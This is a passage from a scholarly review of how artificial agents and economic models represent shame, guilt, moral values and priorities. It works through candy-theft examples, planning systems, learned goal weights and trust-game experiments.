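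Two further meta-analyses measured the effects of shame and guilt on prosocial behaviour, or acting to benefit others. *The effects of shame on prosocial behavior* (Guo, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 effects from 26 papers with 5,823 participants. Ashamed participants behaved more prosocially than controls, especially when others knew of their shame. *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2019) analysed 92 samples with 17,248 people. Making people feel guilty slightly increased prosocial behaviour, and the effect was larger when they could help the person they had wronged.

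Guilt may still lead to repair more reliably than shame does. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* describes an experiment in which participants rated both emotions and decided how many tokens to give someone as compensation. The number rose about twice as steeply with guilt (a coefficient of 0.22) as with shame (0.10), although participants felt the two about equally strongly. But *Maladaptive blame-related action tendencies are associated with vulnerability to major depressive disorder* found that guilt and shame both made people more likely to feel like hiding, and that both made them more likely to feel like apologising, by almost the same amount.

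Guilt can also make people pay without repairing anything. In *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* (Gangemi, Rizzotto and colleagues, 2025), 176 students spent 15 minutes writing about an event that had made them feel either guilty or angry. They then imagined finding a speeding fine of €1,200 at home. They could pay €800 at once, or appeal with a one-third chance of paying nothing and a two-thirds chance of paying the full €1,200, so the expected cost was €800 either way. Of the students who had written about guilt, 78% chose to pay, while 70% of those who had written about anger chose to appeal. Paying did nothing for the people the guilty students had wronged, so the students may have wanted to atone. De Hooge's point about comparisons also applies here. The experiment had no neutral group, so anger could explain some of the difference.

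None of these experiments measured whether ashamed people came to care less about the value they had broken, as the 2015 rule assumes. Someone who hides from Mary may still care about honesty, and a thief who no longer thought theft was wrong would have less reason to hide. The closest evidence comes from Conway and Peetz, as reported in *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept*. They found that people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms tended to make up for it with good deeds, while those who recalled one in abstract terms tended to go on acting in the same way. Perhaps people can see how to make up for a specific act, such as taking Mary's candy, but act dishonestly again if they conclude that they are dishonest.

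### Silencing self-blame

People can also cope without changing the value, through what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. They tell themselves that the act served a good cause, that someone else was responsible, that it did little harm, or that the victim deserved it. They can then violate their standards without condemning themselves. Miceli and Castelfranchi describe similar defences against guilt, in which people deny that they meant any harm, play down the damage, or disparage the victim so that the act looks deserved.

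Someone who does this keeps the principle but changes a belief about the act. Max could still give honesty a 4 but decide that Mary had plenty of candy or would have offered him a piece anyway. In the Turin model, this would mean believing that no violation condition was true.

An excuse about Mary's candy does not make Max any readier to copy her homework, but lowering the priority of honesty, as the 2015 rule does, makes him readier. However, a designer can see from the agent's priorities that honesty has dropped from 4 to 3. An agent that had learned to make excuses would still show a 4, and the designer would have to search its beliefs to find what had gone wrong. Excuses can also come before the act. If Max persuades himself in advance that taking the candy is not really stealing, the look-ahead detects no threat to honesty, and he expects no shame to deter him.

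### Making shame strengthen a value

To make shame improve the agent, a designer could start by giving shame the response that only remorse has under the current rules. Whenever the agent's own action put a value at stake, the agent would adopt the goal of restoring that value and leave its priority unchanged. Max would buy Mary another candy whether or not she had noticed the theft, and because honesty would still have priority 4, he would ask for candy the next time he was moderately hungry.

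If honesty counts as violated only while Max has Mary's candy, he can restore it by eating the candy. The designer would have to define the violation in terms of Mary's loss, so that it ends only when Max replaces the candy or Mary forgives him. The agent also needs something to do when no repair is possible, since that is when people's shame is least constructive.

Another safeguard is a floor that no priority can fall below. If honesty could not drop below 3.6, Max would steal only when the candy was worth more than 8.1, so a theft on a very hungry day would not change what he did on an ordinary one. But the floor works only for the odds the designer assumed. If Mary said yes only three times in ten, honesty would need a priority above 5.3 to stop Max from stealing candy worth 8. *EEGS* (2020) suggests a more flexible safeguard. It describes an agent that uses ethical reasoning to regulate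 its emotions, and such an agent might refuse to lower a priority just to feel better.

Repair goals and floors preserve a value without strengthening it. To strengthen it, the agent would have to learn from shame by raising the priority of the value it had broken. If the first theft raised honesty from 4 to 5, Max would steal only if the candy was worth more than 11.25. The scale stops at 10, so he would not steal again at these odds. He could base the size of the increase on how much worse he felt than he had expected, but the designer would first have to make the two sets of formulas agree, because they currently make him feel worse than expected after every successful theft.

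Raising a value after every violation would also cause trouble in dilemmas. Wallace gives honesty a 7 and loyalty to his cousin an 8.5, so he hands over the key and violates honesty. If each violation added a point, honesty would rise to 8, which is still below loyalty, so he would hand over the key again and honesty would reach 9. He would then refuse his cousin, raising loyalty to 9.5, and keep alternating until both values reached 10 and he had no basis for choosing between them. His shame would have taught him nothing, because every option he had violated a value. The designer could avoid this by raising a value only when the agent had passed over a plan that violated no values, as Max did when he stole the candy instead of asking for it.

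## Trading off values and goals without emotions

The repair goals and floors that would protect Max's honesty work on the number that represents his honesty, so a designer could program them without mentioning shame. The same may be true of the choice between plans, where the Turin group gives emotions their main role.

### Renaming joy and shame

The Turin agent scores a plan by adding expected joy and pride and subtracting expected distress and shame. Suppose a programmer renames joy "goal gained", distress "goal lost", pride "value restored" and shame "value violated" in the code. With honesty at 7, stealing the candy still scores 0.45 and asking scores 2.0, so Max still asks. Every other choice also stays the same, including bad ones such as choosing the longer of two harmful plans because it is longer.

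Battaglino and colleagues write that the emotional reward affects the agent's choices. But as the candy example showed, the program already has all the numbers it uses to calculate that reward before it predicts any feeling.

A programmer can rename the terms in any formula, so being able to rename an emotion doesn't prove that agents never need anything like one. The driver in Taverner and colleagues' model has a mood that changes how much guilt it expects. A programmer could rename the mood, but deleting it would change how the driver behaves. The Turin agent would make the same choices if the programmer deleted the whole emotional step and added up the importances and priorities directly.

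Some philosophers would object that there are no values without emotions, a view that *No Need to Get Emotional?* calls the Dependence Thesis and describes as widely shared. If this is right, a person who gives honesty a 7 does so because dishonesty feels bad, and any calculation with that 7 already depends on a feeling. But the thesis is about where values come from, and the Turin agent gets its 7 from a designer, so any feeling behind the number is the designer's.

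Emotions might also save time. *Emotions in Rational Decision Making* adopts the neurologist Antonio Damasio's idea that emotions act as heuristics and prevent excessive deliberation. Someone who recoils from stealing doesn't stop to work out the odds. The Turin agent doesn't save time this way, because it predicts shame only after tracing the effects of every plan. A planner that dropped a plan at the first dishonest step would save time, but it would need only a list of dishonest acts, not emotions.

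### What the labels are for

A better defence of the labels starts from the Turin agents' purpose as story characters or companions. Besides making choices, such agents should be able to show that a choice was hard, explain it, understand how other people feel about it, and be changed by it.

The score alone does not show whether a choice was hard. With honesty at 7, the theft scores 0.45 because 3.6 of joy barely exceeds 3.15 of shame. If Max cared nothing for honesty and the candy was worth only 1 to him, the theft would also score 0.45, but he would feel no conflict. An animator who wants Max to look torn in one case and bored in the other needs separate terms for joy and shame. A plain value calculation has the same terms under other names, but it doesn't show which reaction suits which combination, such as anger when someone else's wrongdoing also ruins a goal. Ortony and colleagues'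 theory does, so the programmer doesn't have to invent those rules.

Explanations don't need to mention emotions. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, explains the behaviour of belief-desire-intention agents with beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are what the agent considers important. Max could say that he asked because he wanted the candy, thought Mary might agree, and values honesty. In a survey that Winikoff and Sidorenko report in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, participants were especially likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and there was evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. The tested mechanism did not use emotions, so people might like "I would have been ashamed" just as much or more.

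The case for emotion labels is stronger when the agent has to understand other people. *What Do You Care About* (2023) is about inferring values from emotions, which means applying the appraisal rules in reverse. If Mary yells at Max after the theft, he can infer that he has violated one of her values and ruined one of her goals, since anger combines reproach with distress. If she is just as indignant when a stranger steals from another stranger, the value is probably honesty. An agent that can only add up its own goals and values cannot interpret the yelling.

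The agent still doesn't need to use emotions in its own choices. A designer could put the rules about anger and shame into a part of the program that models other people, and let the agent choose its plans by arithmetic. Using one set of rules for both purposes would be simpler and would let the agent say that it expects to feel what it expects others to feel, but it wouldn't change the agent's choices.

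The last item on the list is a lasting effect. Battaglino and Damiano's 2015 coping rule for shame could equally be written without mentioning shame, as "lower a value's priority after violating it". In 2017, another group published an agent without emotions whose values gain and lose urgency with experience.

### Values that run down

The agent in *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) is a robot that orders and serves meals for an elderly person. Its four values are satisfying the user's desires and looking after the user's health, the user's wealth and the sustainability of the meal. The user's appetite for pizza therefore comes under one of these values, as health does, and the robot has no separate category for private goals.

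Each value has a target and a current state, a number for how well the value is satisfied. The state falls over time if nothing promotes the value. For example, someone who has gone without coffee for a long time has a low state for pleasure and needs it more urgently. A value's current importance depends on how far its state is below its target and on its salience, a number for how relevant the value is to the task.

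The robot's options form a tree. To feed the user, it has to choose a meal, prepare it and serve it, and it can do each of these in several ways. The designer marks the branches with their effects on the four values. Eating pizza lowers health by 5, for instance, and walking to the local pizzeria raises it by 4. A constraint solver, which is a program that searches for the best combination of choices allowed by a set of rules, then compares whole routes through the tree. It can therefore take the walk into account when it chooses the pizza. The best route is the one with the lowest total of

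$$\text{salience}\times\big(\max\{\text{target}-\text{state},\,0\}\big)^2$$

over all the values. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones.

In the main example, the four values are equally salient and have targets of 100. Desire is at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The effects of the local pizza are averages, because the robot walks in good weather and drives in bad, and each is equally likely. The last column applies the formula to the published figures:

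| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, but by these figures it should have chosen the frozen meal. Changing the saliences would not make the pizza the better choice, because it is worse than the frozen meal for health, wealth and sustainability, and better only for desire, which is already above its target. Either the published numbers or the reported result must contain a mistake.

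They also report that the robot picks the multinational's pizza if wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, and they attribute this to the money saved. But that pizza saves money only compared with the local pizza, because the frozen meal is cheaper than both. Their other two results look right. The robot picks the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything else.

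These mistakes do not affect the mechanism, which the candy example can illustrate. Suppose enjoyment and honesty have equal salience and a target of 100 each, and enjoyment is at 70. Stealing the candy always works, raises enjoyment by 20 and lowers honesty by 10. Asking for it works 60% of the time, so it raises enjoyment by 12 on average, and does not change honesty.

| State of honesty beforehand | Total for stealing | Total for asking | Choice |
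|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 324 | Steal |
| 100 | 200 | 324 | Steal |
| 90 | 500 | 424 | Ask |

If Max's honesty starts at 100, he steals, which lowers it to 90. The next time he is equally hungry, he asks. He behaves more honestly after one theft, whereas under the 2015 coping rule he behaves less honestly. This resembles the effect of a guilty conscience, but the program only squares shortfalls and adds them up.

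The first row is less appealing because when honesty is above its target, its shortfall is zero even after a theft, so a record of good behaviour lets Max steal once without penalty. Some people may behave this way, but it is a poor rule for a robot in charge of somebody's money. A designer could avoid this by setting the honesty target too high for the state ever to reach.

The model also handles dilemmas poorly. Cranefield and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges human values in a circle with opposing values, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides. They require that opposing values never be important at the same time. This requirement seems to exclude Mark, who has to choose between his career as a judge and his family.

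### Values on priority levels

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks values, whereas the meal robot and the Turin agent both add things up. Each value is a statement about the whole course of a plan, such as "nothing dangerous ever happens", and a plan either satisfies it or doesn't. The designer sorts the values into levels. To compare two plans, the agent starts at the top level and moves down until it finds a level where the plans satisfy different values. If one plan satisfies every value at that level that the other does, plus at least one more, the agent prefers it regardless of the lower levels.

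Grandi and colleagues show why values need to be ranked in levels, using the example of a robot that has two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and can satisfy only one. Without levels, a plan that kills a human looks as good as a plan that leaves the door open, because each satisfies one of the two values.

The agent's desires have their own level. Where that level ranks among the levels of values depends on what Grandi and colleagues call the agent's degree of morality. With two levels of values, desires come before all values at degree 1, between the two levels at degree 2, and last at degree 3.

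Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries blood around a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger is on the top level of its values, and avoiding annoyance is on the next. The robot's desires are to reach its destination and to get there without delay. With a degree of morality of 3, it asks. For an urgent delivery, the degree might drop to 2, and the robot then uses the horn because speed now ranks above politeness. Near the operating theatre, it asks even when the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues recommend never letting this robot's degree fall to 1, which would put its deliveries above safety.

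In the candy example, honesty is the only value, so the degree of morality is either 2 or 1. At 2, honesty comes first, and Max never steals. If he knows that Mary will refuse, he goes without the candy, however hungry he is, because this system doesn't assign strengths to desires. In the Turin model, with honesty at 4 and the usual odds, he steals once the candy is worth more than 9 to him.

At a degree of 1, getting the candy matters more to Max than honesty, but he steals only if he knows that Mary will refuse. If he knows that she will say yes, asking and stealing both get him the candy, so he asks because it is honest. The Turin version of Charlie steals because theft is more likely to work, but in Grandi and colleagues' planner every action has a known result, so it cannot account for probabilities.

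A designer could make hunger matter by lowering Max's degree of morality from 2 to 1 whenever the candy was worth more than 9. But all his desires share one level, so they would all move above honesty, and when he was hungry Max would also be willing to steal a comic he hardly wanted. Under the Turin sum, by contrast, with honesty at 4, a comic worth 3 would never be worth stealing on its own.

Rankings are easy to explain, because one value or set of values always determines the choice between two plans. The robot can say that it asked because the horn would have been dangerous. Such an explanation may not satisfy people, given Winikoff and Sidorenko's evidence against single-factor explanations.

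Rankings do not make planning easier. Comparing two given plans is quick, but Grandi and colleagues prove that checking whether a better plan exists, or whether all the agent's values can be satisfied together, is as hard as classical planning, for which no fast general method is known. The Turin group might therefore not have found a fast logical replacement for the test for dilemmas it dropped in 2013.

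### What a sum can buy and a ranking can block

If an agent decides by adding its values and desires together, a strong enough desire can outweigh any violation of a value. Raising the priority of honesty only partly solves this. With that priority set to 5, Max would not steal a candy worth 10 at the usual odds, but he would if the chance that Mary says yes fell below 0.45. Honesty would rule out theft at any odds only if it outweighed everything a single theft could get him, and a designer can rarely list all of that in advance.

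A ranking doesn't allow a higher value to be traded for any amount of a lower one, which is a great advantage when the value at the top is important enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks an instruction to shut down above whatever task an AI system is helping with, so that no amount of usefulness can outweigh the instruction. But the paper also acknowledges a well-known problem with rankings. A robot that ranks "don't kill" above everyday instructions may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

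Adding up values gives a sensible answer for the coffee trip. Suppose that a coffee is worth 3, a death counts as −1,000,000, and the trip has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. If the robot weights each effect by its probability, the risk subtracts 0.1, and the robot goes. With the same numbers, however, a plan that delivered 400,000 coffees but was certain to kill one person would score +200,000. Most people would find a robot that refused to drive irritating, but they would find one that carried out this plan monstrous.

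Grandi and colleagues' planner avoids the coffee problem only because it leaves out risk. They acknowledge that the system is less suited to values that a plan satisfies by degrees, and a small chance of death is a matter of degree. Once the planner counts risks, two plans almost never tie on the top level, so the lower levels almost never affect the choice. Ignoring any risk of death below a threshold, such as one in a million, would let the robot fetch coffee, but the robot could then also take any number of such risks one after another.

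Small violations cause the same problem as small risks. Suppose Max is diabetic, his blood sugar is dangerously low, and Mary's candy is the only sugar in reach. Under a ranking with honesty at the top, he can't take it even if he will collapse without it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses a similar case, in which a utilitarian calculation favours stealing insulin and an absolute rule favours waiting, so no plan is best by both standards. The paper allows a designer to rank the two moral theories equally, but the agent then needs another way to decide between them.

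The designer could rank life above honesty, which would save Max, but someone has to anticipate each exception. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), the order of objectives changes with the context, and the method worked in simulations and on a mobile robot. The paper assumes that the right order for each context is already known or can be learned from experts, and it acknowledges that choosing the order is an ethical decision.

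Designers also write rankings in ordinary language. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, includes an instruction file with the rule that an agent should choose the action that satisfies the highest-priority value when values conflict. One example ranks care above authority, so the agent should depart from a policy or a supervisor's instruction if following it would cause serious hardship or other meaningful harm. The words "serious" and "meaningful" set a threshold, so that a slight inconvenience does not override an instruction. But the agent still has to judge what counts as serious, and the ranking was supposed to make that kind of weighing unnecessary.

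Combining ranking and summing looks better than using either method alone. The designer could put avoiding a few grave violations first, ignoring risks of them below some threshold, and weigh everything else in a sum. Killing Iphigenia for a fair wind belongs among the grave violations, but taking someone's candy should go in the sum, since hardly anyone thinks a starving child should never do it.

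### Learning when each goal matters

In all these systems, people supply the weights or the order. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent learn when each goal should matter more. They draw on the psychologist Agnes Moors, who argues that emotions arise when high-value goals compete for control of behaviour. They call the weights the agent gives its goals in each situation an "emotional preference".

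Training has two stages. In the first, a controller learns how to act under any set of weights. For every action, it estimates the future reward for each goal separately, multiplies these estimates by the weights and picks the action with the highest total. Liu and colleagues then freeze the controller and train a second network, which looks at the current situation and sets the weights. In symbols, with $s$ for the situation, $w$ for the weights, $e$ for the second network and $Q$ for the controller's estimates,

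$$w=e(s),\qquad \text{action}=\arg\max_a\; w\cdot Q(s,a,w).$$

The second network gets a reward of 1 for every step the agent survives and nothing for reaching the separate goals. No built-in rule makes it prioritize energy when energy is low.

The main experiment takes place on a grid of nine squares with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. The agent starts with 6 units of energy, and every action uses one. Picking fruit counts as achievement, and a battery restores the agent's energy to full. The game ends when the energy runs out or the agent asks for help. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over 200,000 games:

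| Method | Steps survived | Fruits picked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly to survive, with no weights | 16.00 | 0.09 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first while batteries remain | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights: half energy, half achievement | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first when energy is low | 11.81 | 1.47 |

The learned weights changed sensibly with the situation. In one typical game, the agent put energy first until it had collected a battery, then switched to achievement and picked fruit, and switched back when its energy ran low. In 93% of the situations where the agent gave almost all the weight to achievement, there were no batteries left to collect.

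Adjusting priorities to the situation clearly helped in this game, but learning the adjustments helped much less. The better of the two hand-written rules, which fits in one line, came within half a step of the learned weights. The agent trained directly to survive did best. Liu and colleagues explain that the second network is at a disadvantage because it can only choose among behaviours the controller already has, and they prove that the disadvantage disappears if those behaviours include the best possible one. They regard the extra fruit as a sign of richer behaviour, although the measure the network was trained on gives fruit no value.

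A second game added a safety goal and squares that could end the game at random. The top three methods ranked as before, with 16.26 steps for direct training, 14.81 for learned weights and 14.39 for the better hand-written rule. But sometimes the agent gave energy the highest weight when no batteries were left. The controller had had little practice in such situations, and the actions it took when energy came first happened to prolong the game. Anyone who read the weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the agent was looking for energy. Liu and colleagues mention this risk and suggest monitoring the weights and setting a minimum weight for safety.

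They use the word "emotional" without claiming that the agent feels anything, and they list what the model leaves out, including appraisal, bodily responses and social understanding. The network has no memory, so it can have nothing like a lingering mood. All the experiments took place in small artificial worlds, with survival as the only overall goal.

These results would be the same if the "emotional preference" were called a "set of weights". Still, the network lets Liu and colleagues' agent change its priorities before it acts, which is closer to what fear or hunger seems to do to people. In the Turin formula, Max's priority for honesty is the same whether he is alone or in company, full or starving, and only coping after the act can change it.

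However, none of its goals is a moral value. If Liu and colleagues added honesty to the list, the second network would learn to give it weight only where honesty helped the agent survive. Max would be honest while Mary was likely to catch him and cut off his candy, but might stop as soon as she left the room.

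## Guilt as a cost in games and populations

An agent that has learned honesty only as a means of survival has no reason to be honest once Mary leaves the room. In one economic model, Max would still have a reason, because he dislikes disappointing people and Mary expects to find her candy when she comes back. The model measures people's disappointment in money and doesn't assume that Max has any principles.

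### Letting someone down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, start from the psychological finding that people feel guilty about hurting someone close to them and about failing to live up to that person's expectations. In their model, one player lets another down if his choice leaves her with less money than she expected before the game began. His utility is

$$u=m-\theta\,(D-D_{\min}),\qquad D=\max\{\text{what she expected}-\text{what she got},\;0\}.$$

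Here *m* is his own money, and *D* is how far she falls short of what she expected. $D_{\min}$ is the smallest shortfall he could have left her with, given what everyone else did, so he feels no guilt for losses he couldn't have prevented. His sensitivity to guilt, θ, is zero or higher. He doesn't know what she expects, so he uses his own estimate.

In the Turin model, shame depends on which values Max violates, and violating honesty counts once however much he takes, so he would rather empty Mary's schoolbag than steal only the candy. Guilt aversion avoids this mistake because guilt grows with Mary's loss. Suppose that the candy, the comic and the toy car are each worth 3 to both Max and Mary, that she expects to keep all three, and that his sensitivity to guilt is 1.5. Taking the candy gives him 3 − 1.5 × 3 = −1.5, and taking everything gives him 9 − 1.5 × 9 = −4.5.

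But Mary's expectations protect her only while she has them. If Max has taken so much from her that she expects to keep only a third of what she brings, he lets her down by only 3 when he takes everything, and his payoff is 9 − 1.5 × 3 = +4.5. Repeated theft has much the same result here as under the 2015 coping rule, though it wears down Mary's confidence rather than Max's honesty.

Expectations can also be too high. If Mary were sure that Max would give her his lunch money, he would feel guilty about buying lunch, although no principle obliges him to give it to her. A Turin agent would feel nothing unless its designer had listed generosity among its values.

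Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this version simple guilt, and they add a second version, guilt from blame, in which a player cares about how far others think he meant to let them down. In their example, Ann and Bob decide at the same time whether to steal Cleo's 2 dollars. A lone thief gets both dollars, and two thieves get one each. Suppose Ann's sensitivity to guilt is 1.5 and she thinks Bob won't steal. With simple guilt, stealing gives her 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1, so she doesn't steal either. With guilt from blame, her payoff also depends on what Cleo concludes. Cleo sees only that her money is gone, and if she suspects both equally, Ann carries half the blame. Stealing then gives Ann 2 − 1.5 × 1 = +0.5, so she steals. Guilt from blame therefore has the weakness already described for shame that forecasts other people's reactions, because a player can avoid it by hiding an act as effectively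 as by not doing it.

If everybody expects both Ann and Bob to steal, neither feels any guilt, however sensitive they are, because Cleo expects to end up with nothing and so isn't disappointed. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally that, in games where everyone moves at once and chance plays no part, any outcome that is stable among selfish players remains stable when the players are prone to guilt. They also prove that simple guilt can make better outcomes stable. If chance plays no part and every alternative to an outcome would leave somebody worse off, players who are sensitive enough can sustain that outcome, provided they expect it of each other. So guilt makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and which outcome a group gets depends on what its members expect.

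In another of their examples, Ann chooses between giving Bob 5 dollars for certain and a gamble that gives him 0 or 12 with equal chances. She earns the same either way. If Bob thinks she will gamble, he expects 6 dollars on average. The gamble would then let him down by 6 half the time, or 3 on average, while the safe choice would let him down by only 1. Ann therefore chooses the safe option if she is at all prone to guilt, even though the gamble pays Bob more on average. A counsellor that tried to minimise guilt in this way would tend to give overly cautious advice.

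### A trust game with a die

Economists have mostly tested guilt aversion in games where one person can exploit another's trust. In the best-known version, from *Promises and Partnership* by Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), Ann first chooses whether to stay out or go in. If she stays out, both players get 5 dollars. If she goes in, Bob can keep 14 dollars and leave her with nothing, or he can roll a die. If he rolls, he gets 10 dollars, and Ann gets 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. When Ann gets nothing, she cannot tell whether Bob kept the money or rolled the die and she was unlucky.

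Suppose for simplicity that rolling gives Ann exactly 10, and let *q* be the probability that she gives to Bob's cooperating, as far as he can guess. She expects 10*q*, so if he keeps the money, he lets her down by 10*q*. He cooperates when

$$10\;\geq\;14-\theta\times 10q,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \theta q\geq 0.4.$$

With a sensitivity of 1, Bob cooperates if he thinks Ann is at least 40% confident in him. With a sensitivity of 0.5, he has to think she is at least 80% confident, and with a sensitivity below 0.4, he keeps the money even if he thinks she trusts him completely. Because of the die, Ann sometimes gets nothing even when Bob rolls, so rolling spares her only five sixths of the disappointment on average. This raises the threshold for θ*q* from 0.4 to 0.48.

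Bob can also infer what Ann expects from her choice to go in. She gives up a guaranteed 5 dollars, so if she cares only about money, she must expect at least 5 from him, which puts *q* at 0.5 or more. In the simplified game, a sensitivity of 0.8 is then enough to make him cooperate. By this reasoning, the more Ann gives up to trust Bob, the more she must be counting on him and the guiltier he should feel about cheating her.

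A Turin agent in Bob's place would weigh the extra 4 dollars against a value such as loyalty. If each plan took one action and could not fail, the agent would cooperate whenever loyalty had a priority of 4 or more, whatever Ann expected. Both models can therefore explain why Bob cooperates, but they differ on whether he would change his behavior if he learned that Ann expected more or less of him.

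Charness and Dufwenberg found signs that he would. When the second player could send the first a message beforehand, such as a promise to roll, expectations and cooperation both rose. Even without messages, players who rolled believed, on average, that their partners put the chance of a roll at 54.2%, while those who kept the money believed their partners put it at 39.6%.

Charness and Dufwenberg recognised that this evidence could also reflect the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Someone who intends to roll for another reason, such as loyalty, may suppose that most people would roll and that his partner expects him to. His intention would then explain his belief about her expectations, but guilt aversion requires the reverse.

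### Telling players what their partners expect

In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues removed this ambiguity by telling the second player what the first had guessed. In their simplest experiment, Swedish students received 120 kronor and decided how much to leave for a student in another room. The recipients had already guessed how much people would give on average, and the best guess won 100 kronor. They didn't know the givers would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Each giver read their own recipient's guess, went behind a screen and sealed the money in an envelope, so that neither the other students nor the experimenters knew who gave what.

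The second experiment used Norwegian students and a trust game without a die. The first player could send 50 kroner, which the researchers multiplied by five, and the second decided how much of the 250 to return. The third experiment repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game with kroner in place of dollars. In the table, the last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published correlations and the number of pairs:

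| Experiment | Pairs | Average guess | Average behaviour | Correlation between guess and behaviour | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing 120 kronor | 84 | 32% given | 24% given | −0.08 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| Returning part of 250 kroner | 88 | 41% returned | 43% returned | 0.09 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Trust game with a die | 44 | 43% roll | 61% rolled | −0.07 | −0.36 to 0.23 |

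In all three games, people whose partners expected more gave hardly any more than others did, though strong guilt aversion would have led them to give more. In the game with the die, players who rolled had seen slightly lower guesses (41.6% on average) than players who kept the money (45.7%), the reverse of what Charness and Dufwenberg found. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that false consensus may have produced the earlier result.

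Guilt from blame does not explain the generosity either. Almost two thirds of the Swedish students gave something behind the screen, where nobody could have blamed them individually, and nearly a fifth split the money equally. They had some motive other than the recipient's expectations or the fear of being found out, possibly a value such as fairness.

The experiments make a strong link between expectations and generosity very unlikely, but the intervals in the last column still allow for some guilt aversion. A correlation of 0.1 is compatible with all three experiments, and a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with both trust games.

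A study could miss a real effect if people care only about reasonable expectations. Khalmetski (2016), among others, found that people share more as they think the other person expects more, up to a point, and then share less. This rise and fall can produce a correlation near zero. But it doesn't explain the Swedish result, because the correlation stayed near zero, moving from −0.08 to −0.01, when Ellingsen and colleagues left out the six recipients who had guessed they would get more than half.

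Reciprocity could also be cancelling out the effect of guilt in the averages. If Ann goes in because she is sure of being repaid, she is being less generous than if she expected little, so someone who repays kindness with kindness owes her less. High expectations would then make guilt-averse players give more and reciprocal players give less. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, tested whether the two effects offset each other in this way and found little evidence that they do.

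### Promises and fairness

The players in Ellingsen and colleagues' study could not talk to each other, so the results don't show how promises affect behavior. Suppose Max promises Mary half of his sandwich, but she never receives the message. She expects nothing, so guilt aversion gives him no reason to share. But if he thinks people should keep their promises, he still has a reason to share.

Vanberg (2008) ran an experiment that varied promises and expectations independently, and he concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. Later experiments have had mixed results. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) also varied expectations independently and found that people who had made a promise avoided disappointing the person who relied on it. They proposed a conditional version of guilt aversion to explain this. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found support for promises as commitments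 in 2019 and for expectations in 2023.

*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2024) reviews this dispute in its introduction and takes a different approach. Its experiment changes how much money the first player can win or lose while keeping the second player's payoffs the same. This tests guilt aversion against inequity aversion, a theory by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that people dislike having either more or less than others.

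The two theories make different predictions when the payoffs of the simplified trust game change. Suppose that Bob dislikes inequality, losing 0.3 of utility for every dollar he has more than Ann and 0.4 for every dollar he has less. In the original game, sharing gives both of them 10, which is worth 10 to Bob. Keeping 14 while she has nothing is worth 14 − 0.3 × 14 = 9.8, so he shares. If Ann's payoffs are doubled, sharing leaves Bob with 10 and Ann with 20, which is worth 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6 to him. Keeping the money is still worth 9.8, so he keeps it. A guilt-averse Bob would instead become more willing to share, because Ann now stands to lose 20, which halves the threshold for cooperation from 0.4 to 0.2. A Turin agent that valued only loyalty would make the same choice in both games, because cheating violates loyalty however much Ann loses.

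| | Original payoffs | First player's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| First players who trusted | 34.4% | 14.1% |
| Second players who shared | 44.1% | 20.3% |
| Second players' estimate of how likely their partners thought sharing was | 35% | 20% |

Doubling the first player's payoffs cut sharing by more than half, as inequity aversion predicts. On the averages in the table, guilt aversion does not explain this drop, even though second players thought their partners expected less of them. Their estimates fell from 35% to 20%, but the money at stake for the first player doubled, so the disappointment a second player would have caused rose by about a seventh. If guilt alone had driven their choices, sharing should have increased slightly.

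The result is evidence against guilt as the main motive, at least when the person who trusts is much better off than the person she trusts. But people may feel less guilty about disappointing someone rich. If so, guilt and fairness are harder to separate than the formulas imply.

Other work still finds that guilt aversion is common. In *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025) had second players fill in a questionnaire that revealed how much they cared about guilt and reciprocity. In the main treatment, both members of each pair then saw the answers. People differed a good deal, but guilt aversion was the most common motive, and behaviour and expectations moved in the directions the theory predicts. But the study relies on what people say about their own motives, and someone who thinks cheating is wrong may well describe that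 as not wanting to let anyone down.

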